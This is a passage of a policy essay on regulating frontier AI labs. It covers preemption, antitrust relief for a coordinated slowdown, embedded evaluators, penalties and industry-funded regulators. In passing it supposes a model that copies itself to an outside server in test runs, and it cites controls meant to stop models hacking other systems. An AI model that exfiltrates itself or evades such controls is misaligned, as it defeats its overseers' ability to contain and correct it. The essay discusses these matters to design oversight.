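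Some protection from liability makes sense. A verifier with a few dozen employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and without protection, perhaps few organisations would take the job. But each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, which would have a commercial reason to be lenient and almost no fear of being sued. The government could still revoke its licence. A cap on damages, with full liability for gross negligence, would keep verifiers in business and give them more reason to check developers carefully.

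### Drafting the exchange

A legislator who decides to trade away some state power can limit the cost through three features of the text.

**Narrow subject matter.** The bill should override state duties only where it creates federal ones, and only for the companies that have to meet them. One sentence could fix most of the mismatch in Section 9:

> This section overrides a state requirement only for a developer that must comply with a federal requirement on the same subject, and only while that federal requirement is in force.

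A developer below the federal threshold would then remain subject to state law. If officials later raised the threshold, states would regain authority over every company it no longer covered. The bill should also state that it preserves negligence and product liability claims, so that no company can argue that a federal audit replaced them.

In the June draft, the preemption and the main federal duties would both have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies that wanted to keep the preemption would have had to accept the duties again. But if Congress had failed to agree on renewal, the federal audits would have ended too. It would be safer to make the duties permanent and let only the preemption expire. Companies would concede somewhat less in exchange for temporary preemption, but they would have to show Congress every few years that it was still worth having.

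Preemption, like any concession, should begin only when the duties companies accept in exchange begin. For audits, that means after the licensing rules are final and enough verifiers are licensed to do the work. Companies would then want the agency to finish quickly, but they would still lobby it for weak rules, so Congress should specify in the law what audits must cover at a minimum.

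## Trading antitrust relief for a supervised slowdown

AI companies also want relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They say they need it to slow down together. A legislator may be more willing to grant this than preemption, because a slowdown is meant to protect the public. But a slowdown could also save the companies a great deal of money.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

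Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests. Agreements to fix prices or cut output are normally illegal *per se*, meaning that the court doesn't consider the companies' reasons or the agreement's effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice of test to decide any case about an agreement to pace AI development. If a court saw the agreement as a bare promise to produce less, a safety justification would probably not save it.

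Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. A professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that companies cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A lab that says the AI race is too dangerous to continue is making a similar claim.

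Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and executives who run a clear-cut cartel can go to prison. A company that slows down without coordinating with its competitors faces neither penalty.

An agreement between labs to slow down is suspect under antitrust law because it can protect profits as well as reduce danger. Suppose two labs each spend $6 billion training a new generation of models every six months, because each fears losing customers to the other. If they agree to release a generation every nine months instead, each lab's training costs fall from $12 billion a year to $8 billion, and neither loses customers to the other. Their safety teams get three more months with each model, but subscribers pay the same monthly price and wait longer for a better product.

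The labs save the $4 billion even if their safety teams do nothing useful with the extra time, but the public gains only if the teams use it for useful safety work. Anyone who permits such an agreement should therefore require that work as well as the delay.

### What the companies asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards "as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The limits might cover how much computing power a lab uses for training, how it structures its training runs, and how far it lets AI improve AI. Amodei added that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Holland & Knight quote a footnote describing this support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

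Elsewhere in the essay, he made a smaller request. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes the request as a waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits on pace.

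If the labs had permission to discuss a limit but not to adopt one, they would still need further permission, or a government order, before slowing down together. Talking alone could still lead to delays. For example, a lab that knows its rival plans nothing new before June can safely put off its own release, even if neither has promised anything.

Even in September, Amodei considered regulation more effective than a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it would reach those unwilling to cooperate. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only step Anthropic took alone was to admit embedded evaluators, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down.

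The request that reached Washington sounds broader than the one in the essay. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. A legislator would be bargaining mostly over the difference between a "narrow waiver" for conversations and a "broad exemption" for a slowdown, so she should ask each company for its proposed wording before discussing anything else.

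### How antitrust officials replied

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A legal analysis on Mondaq collects his reply and several others. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting." The department is reportedly considering new guidance.

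Two prominent enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's job, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Khan again pointed to existing laws on dangerous products, which contain no exception for AI.

Ferguson's remark fits some agreements better than others. If the leading labs slowed down and everyone else carried on, smaller companies would catch up, which would reduce the leaders' advantage rather than protect it. The danger he describes arises when the leaders also write the standards that others must meet. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it.

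Kanter is convincing about security flaws and testing methods, but less so about pace, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the antitrust division, thinks this is why the labs want an exemption, according to the French technology site Clubic. Sacks nevertheless told Amodei and Altman to slow down without one. In a post that Townhall reproduced, he wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Yet later in the post he suggested that the two companies, which he had just called a duopoly, could prevent superintelligence if they "agree not to build it". The Sherman Act might forbid such an agreement.

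David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, made the best legal case for cooperation. Clubic reports his argument that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. Some invented figures show how that could be true. Suppose AI services will be worth $1 trillion to customers over the next decade, and a race carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys all of that value. A slowdown costs customers $20 billion in delayed products and cuts the chance of disaster to 2 per cent:

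Expected value saved = (0.05 − 0.02) × $1,000 billion = $30 billion

Customers gain a net $10 billion, even without counting the lives saved. But if the slowdown cut the chance only to 4 per cent, it would save $10 billion and cost $20 billion. A judge would have to decide which estimate to believe, and AI experts' estimates differ by far more than these two do.

Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a court may allow companies to restrict competition if the restriction is a reasonably necessary part of a larger, legitimate cooperation. If labs jointly ran a six-week test for a dangerous behavior and agreed not to release their models until it finished, the delay would be ancillary to the test. An agreement only to wait six weeks would not qualify, because it would not be part of any larger cooperation. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy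 group, thinks the labs limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One doubted that the engineers' case allows officials to weigh safety against competition at all. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the experts itself and published no count of their answers. But its members would often benefit from looser antitrust rules, so it is notable that it reported so little support for an exemption.

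### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI, the maker of Grok) and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They say that Amodei proposed a joint slowdown, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly accepted it the same day, and that this amounted to an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable.

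Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement helps both sides, because it supplies a motive for an agreement but also suggests that the labs were still racing in July.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the companies made an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that point to an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. Competitors can reach an illegal agreement through public statements, but these executives named no date, no amount of computing power and no penalty for backing out. In his essay, Amodei treated coordination as still needing the government's help. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, but the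 companies kept releasing more capable models in the following weeks.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law would not help them if they did, because it does not punish people for petitioning the government. The Supreme Court relied on that principle in 1961 when it held that railroads could campaign together for laws that hurt truckers.

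Companies lose that protection if they jointly withhold their services until the government gives them what they want. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants once refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal *per se*, however good the cause. Labs may therefore lobby together for a pacing law, but they would take a serious risk if they agreed to hold back their models until Congress passed one.

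The companies had not commented when the lawsuit was first reported, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. Even a weak case can discourage lawful cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. A government investigation could be worse. Clubic warns that one could last years, require millions of pages of documents and end without a finding of wrongdoing.

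### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

Talks about safety technology can turn into an agreement not to improve it. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for such an agreement. Daimler, the third carmaker involved, escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

The companies had been holding technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged confidential information about these plans. Each could then be confident that the others would not advertise a car much cleaner than the law required, although they all had the technology to build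 one. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel even though the companies had not fixed any prices.

The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, namely their work on a standard filler neck for the tank, the quality of the liquid and shared software for dosing it. A standard filler neck lets drivers use any pump, and it does not stop a company from building a cleaner engine.

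American carmakers had faced a similar accusation half a century earlier. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for using a joint research program to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt.

In the same way, AI labs could share a test that detects when a model tries to copy itself and still compete to have the safest model. If they also agreed not to test for longer than four weeks, or not to publish results that made other labs look careless, they would be doing what the carmakers did with their tanks. Alford has warned that a joint decision not to deploy safety measures could expose the labs to a charge of fixing quality.

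A pacing agreement has a better purpose than the carmakers' deal, which made the air dirtier than it had to be. But the carmakers also had a legitimate topic to discuss, nozzles, and outsiders could not tell when they moved on to tank sizes. So officials who permit safety talks need to listen in on them. The permission should also state that any common standard is a minimum, so that every company can do more.

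### Choosing a legal instrument

The government has several ways to allow cooperation, and they differ most in what they would allow the labs to do about pace:

| Instrument | What it permits | Who supervises | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-review letter | A specific plan that companies describe in advance | The Justice Department, which can change its mind | Usually a published account of the plan and its limits |
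| Agency guidance | General categories of technical sharing | Nobody routinely; the agencies can still sue | Faster warnings, if companies choose to share them |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, with a lower risk of large damages | Courts, if someone sues | Notice of who is taking part, and any results they publish |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress writes, possibly including limits on pace | Whomever Congress appoints | Whatever Congress demands in return |
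| Limit set by government | No agreement between companies is necessary | An agency that can inspect and punish | A limit that binds every covered company |

Guidance is probably enough to let companies share information about dangers. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a statement on cybersecurity that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as the signature of an attack, was unlikely to break antitrust law. They distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans. Similar guidance for AI could cover dangerous behavior found in testing and ways to contain it. It would do little to help companies coordinate the pace of development, because release dates and training budgets are business plans, which the 2014 statement left out.

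Guidance is also overdue. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. Comments closed in May, and AI Central reported that the agencies had issued nothing since. One think tank, ICLE, suggested a safe harbor for research collaborations with no more than 25 per cent of a market, a limit the leading labs together would almost certainly exceed.

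A business-review letter gives more certainty about a particular plan, and Woodward's invitation suggests that the department would consider one. The department can act quickly. In April 2020 it took only days to approve a plan by medical distributors to work with federal emergency officials on supplying masks and gowns. But a letter states only what the department itself intends to do, so subscribers or a state attorney general could still sue, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

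Companies may also hesitate to rely on officials who answer to the president. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to make cleaner cars than President Trump's administration wanted to require. It dropped the case months later. Ferguson reportedly told a conference that Trump would have the final say on AI policy, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow down.

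The National Cooperative Research and Production Act dates from 1984, when Congress wanted to encourage American companies to do research together. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government pay only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. But the protection, which the law firm Holland & Knight calls partial, excludes most agreements that restrict what members do in their own laboratories. AI labs could use the Act to run a joint safety institute, but not to agree that each will train fewer models.

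Only an exemption passed by Congress could protect a private agreement on pace from every kind of antitrust suit. An agency cannot create one by issuing guidance, according to the analysis on Mondaq. Congress has written narrow exemptions before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but not companies that fix prices or share plans for future competition. The Defense Production Act protects some government-sponsored agreements between companies for national defence, on stricter terms. The attorney general must first find that no method less harmful to competition would work, and the companies must keep records of their meetings. That Act is mainly meant to increase production, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown.

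If the government sets the limit itself, the antitrust problem largely disappears. A lab that obeys a legal waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November, has not agreed to anything with its rivals. The limit also applies to labs that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, and an agency can change or remove it without asking the companies.

Any limit on pace is hard to enforce, whoever sets it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei has conceded that labs might find ways around limits on computing power and other inputs. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records, which is easier to demand under a law than under a private agreement.

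Congress may take years to pass such a law, so supervised talks could be useful in the meantime. Even some opponents of an exemption accept this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but they also offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

### An example of a narrow permission

Suppose Congress decides to protect safety talks between frontier developers from antitrust suits, and gives a federal agency the power to order a short delay. The permission could have these terms:

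- Subjects. The companies may discuss dangerous behavior they have seen in their models, security flaws, methods of testing and containment, and how long a particular safety check takes.
- Forbidden topics. They may not discuss prices, customers, costs, hiring, investment, release dates or the size of planned training runs. They may not agree with one another to slow down.
- Records. The agency keeps a full transcript and publishes a summary within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Companies keep all related messages for five years.
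- Observers. An antitrust lawyer from the Justice Department and a government AI tester attend every meeting, and either can end it. The government pays them both.
- Access. Any developer that the federal safety law covers may attend, and anyone may use the resulting tests without charge. No company has to limit itself to the common standard.
- Expiry. The permission ends after two years unless Congress renews it. A company that raises a forbidden topic loses its protection for that meeting.

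Paying the observers with public money avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a lab pays its evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture could be useful inside Anthropic, but it should not decide whether Anthropic's conversation with OpenAI has gone too far.

Suppose Lab A finds its newest model copying itself to an outside server in 4 of 200 test runs. It describes the test at a meeting, and Lab B repeats it with a similar result. Both labs believe nobody should use such a model for AI research until the fault is fixed, which might take 60 days. The permission would not let them agree on 60 days between themselves. Each can instead send its evidence to the agency, which runs the test on its own machines and orders a 45-day wait for any model that fails. The order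 also applies to Lab C, which stayed away from the meeting. Lab A can still choose to wait the full 60 days.

This design has a weakness if Congress permits the talks but refuses to give the agency power to order a delay. The labs could then identify a danger together but could not act on it jointly. In that case, Congress might let the agency approve a joint pause of at most 90 days, but only after the agency publishes a finding that the pause addresses a specific danger. Because a pause can save the labs money, as in the nine-month schedule example, the agency could require them to spend the savings on safety work that outside researchers can check.

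How much a legislator can ask for depends on which permission she offers. If Kanter is right that companies may already share safety information, antitrust protection for such talks gives them little beyond legal certainty, and she should not expect large concessions in return. Protection for a joint pause is worth far more to them, but it also poses the greatest risk to the public. She could reasonably insist on embedded evaluators and published safety results before granting it. If a company turns down the narrow permission and asks to discuss release dates too, she should ask what danger those discussions would reduce that an order from the agency would not.

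## Writing terms that hold when a company's interest changes

A company can accept a duty in good faith and later find it too burdensome. This may have happened with Anthropic's best-known safety promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

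Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the strongest safeguards would need cooperation from the whole industry, and that American politics had turned against regulation. The first reason is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and it is serious. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and nobody outside the company had the power to object to the withdrawal.

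The change doesn't show that the original promise was insincere. Anthropic announced the change openly, and has since delayed a training run though no policy required it to. But Amodei made a similar promise in November. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would learn that he was wrong. The promise has no test, deadline or outside judge, so a legislator should concede nothing in return for it.

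### One document for the law and another for the company

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. thezvi complains that the company made one submission for the law and another "for real", and he expects any developer could treat mandatory risk reports the same way.

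When Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, it said that the framework covers what the law requires, while the policy describes what the company considers best practice, which may go further. That is reasonable, but it means the law creates a bad incentive. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework but not for rewriting the policy, so a company in that position has reason to promise little in the binding document and put its ambitions in the other.

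Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the framework's minimum contents themselves. They can also make the company list every difference between the framework it files and the policy its staff follow. An evaluator inside the company could check which of the two the staff actually use.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

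1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but they also answer to a regulator. The accord has no regulator, deadline or penalty, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a week each year and claim to have kept its word.

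The accord's signatories agreed that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A member of Congress could put the four layers into a bill, add an enforcement clause and ask all six companies to support it.

The accord has had some effect. When OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, it said the arrangement supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Nobody could have sued OpenAI for breaking the accord, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue the company that same week, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

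### What evaluators were promised and what they received

In September Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, give them access like an employee's, and let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised to do the same. The companies then began negotiating the details with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

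The two companies ended up offering quite different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* give the details for Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives most of those for OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic, from 15 October | Four assessors at OpenAI, from 16 November |
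|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records, which differ for each assessor; no access to internal Slack messages |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, but can ask for others |
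| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, and METR may say whether it agrees | Apollo must consider requests to remove confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. But METR was the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

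Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which is less independent than METR. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from evaluators, noted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, argued that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The American Conservative seems to have mistaken Anthropic's $1 billion for a payment to Accenture.

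OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. METR will study misbehavior in a single large training run, which OpenAI conceded in a footnote was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI also approves members of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). thezvi calls the four projects worthwhile but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

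OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that reply and a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

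Employees may also be afraid to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, such fear could keep an evaluator from learning much from staff it has every right to interview.

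Generous access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much, either. METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models was heavily redacted. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, and a regulator who received the full text could judge them without publishing it.

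### Clauses and the failures they prevent

Altman and Amodei made the same promise, and their companies gave it different meanings. A law that merely required "employee-like access" would leave lawyers to argue over the phrase. Legislators can settle most such arguments in advance. The figures here are examples:

| Term | How it might read | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable duty | Evaluators get the model 30 days before release, along with training records and staff messages about safety | The company claims to be open while withholding what matters |
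| Independent auditor | An agency chooses the auditor by lot and pays it from a levy on all covered developers | The auditor goes easy on the company to win the next contract |
| Public reporting | The auditor publishes within 60 days; the agency sees the full text and rules on each redaction | The company hides a bad result as a trade secret |
| Penalty that grows with revenue | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue | A fixed fine becomes trivial as the company grows |
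| Benefit after performance | Legal relief starts when the company passes its first audit | The company takes the benefit, then lobbies against the duty |
| Automatic review | The agency must confirm or revise each test every two years | Companies keep passing a test that no longer detects anything |
| Withdrawal on breach | Relief stops for new models until the company corrects a serious breach | The company keeps a benefit it no longer earns |

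Measurable duties are harder to write for AI than for most products. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. So a law can't treat a model as safe just because it scores above some number. It can require a company to run certain tests, keep the records and admit evaluators for a fixed period, all of which inspectors can verify. But a company could do all this and still ignore an obvious danger, so the law should also include a general duty of reasonable care. That duty is vaguer, but it covers dangers nobody thought to list.

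Choosing auditors by lot requires enough auditors, and most are small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". A levy would help, and Anthropic would find one hard to oppose after suggesting a common fund in its June framework.

Automatic review matters because agencies seldom update their rules without a deadline. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how changing a rule has become so slow and legally risky that many agencies avoid it. It concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, which are harder for an industry to shape in its favor. This is a good reason not to write one company's current practices into a statute, but a weaker argument against duties to test and report, which are meant to reveal a danger before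 anyone has been hurt and can sue. If the agency misses its review deadline, the old duty should stay in force, unlike the preemption discussed earlier, which should expire on a set date.

A legislator should also consider whether regulators would be willing to withdraw the benefit. If the only sanction would shut down a service that millions of people use, officials will hesitate to impose it. They might be willing to suspend the benefit for new models alone.

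### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the law requires a 60-day wait before a lab uses a new model for AI research, and a lab would gain $300 million by ignoring it. A fine deters the lab only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach

| Fine | Chance of detection | Average cost of the fine | Lab's average result if it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | $100 million | Gains $200 million |
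| $400 million | 100% | $400 million | Loses $100 million |
| $400 million | 50% | $200 million | Gains $100 million |
| $700 million | 50% | $350 million | Loses $50 million |

A $400 million fine is large enough if the government catches every breach, but if it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed $600 million. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $10 million a day, the fine for a 60-day breach would be exactly $600 million, which is not quite enough.

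Better inspection reduces the necessary fine. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 90 per cent, a fine above about $333 million would be enough. Withdrawing a benefit also reduces the necessary fine. If the lab would also lose legal relief worth $150 million when caught, the fine needed at 50 per cent detection falls from $600 million to $450 million.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in revenue, which is more than enough in this example. It is only about $15 million for a lab with $500 million in revenue, although the smaller lab might gain just as much by breaking the rule. Raising the percentage helps only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has.

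The law could instead ban a lab that skipped the 60-day wait from using the model for research for longer than the time it had gained. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the ban would have to exceed 120 days to deter skipping. Officials wouldn't need to estimate what a day is worth to the lab, but they would have to discover the breach before the model became obsolete.

All these calculations assume that executives weigh costs against benefits and expect to be around to pay any penalty. An executive who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the world economy might accept any fine, so the government also needs the power to stop a training run.

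### A regulator funded by the industry

Whoever enforces these terms could come to serve the companies instead of the public. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

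Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a new body that would vet advanced models and report to the SEC. Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. Hassabis had just published a similar idea, which Altman and Musk praised. The labs wanted predictable treatment after the government's sudden intervention in June.

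When Sacks called an industry-funded testing body a "DMV for AI" in August, he was objecting to delay. He had already blamed the success of a new Chinese model partly on America "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models. Delay does harm companies, especially those with a single product. But the comparison leaves out another risk, because motorists don't control the DMV. A regulator that the leading labs controlled might approve their models quickly and delay everyone else's, so the law should set the same deadlines for every applicant. It should also specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, the labs that fund the regulator will have an incentive to keep it short of staff.

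FINRA is an imperfect model for AI in two ways. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm provides much of its income, whereas a frontier AI regulator might depend on six or seven firms for its funding. FINRA also does little to vet particular investments before firms sell them, whereas vetting products before sale would be the AI regulator's main task.

The Constitution may limit such a body's powers too. In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a paper listed in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier examines whether Congress could give a private organisation this much authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably may not expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision. Requiring a government agency to review the AI body's important decisions would therefore make the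 body easier to defend in court and harder to capture.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. For example, an industry body could reasonably maintain a library of tests while a public agency decides who has failed them.

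Companies can also influence a regulator through the people who run it. Mark Zuckerberg told Trump in August that he opposed the FINRA plan. According to one person briefed on the call, he urged Trump to appoint people who favored light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan. ANI's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* relays the story from Politico. A company that fails to prevent the creation of a regulator can still get light regulation if its preferred people are appointed. Congress can make this harder by setting fixed terms, reserving most seats for people without financial ties to AI companies, and barring members from working for those companies for some years after they leave.

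### Competing private regulators

Dean Ball's proposal and California's SB 813 rely on several private organisations instead of one. In theory, competition should lead them to invent better tests. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay such organisations.

Each regulator in the model first decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to be careful. Some companies are always careful, some never are, and some are careful only when they face a good regulator. The result depends largely on this last group. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied whichever strategies were earning the most.

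Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because, when a regulator tests well, companies behave and the regulator earns nothing. It then stops investing in tests, and the companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have caught.

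A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million per company, poor testing costs nothing and catches nobody, and the government's payment is $3 million. Suppose also that all the companies behave only when the testing is good.

| Payment scheme | Profit from good testing | Profit from poor testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −$1 million | 0 |
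| Payment unless the government finds a miss | $2 million | $3 million if the government never finds the miss; 0 if it always does |

Under the second scheme, good testing pays better only if the government discovers more than a third of the misses. The government therefore still needs capable inspectors, even with private regulators. Bova and colleagues agree, but they also find that when the risks are uncertain, such a market can balance safety against excessive regulation better than direct government control can.

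The model matches companies with regulators, so its result may not hold if companies can choose a lenient regulator, as they could under Ball's scheme.

### Giving outsiders a seat

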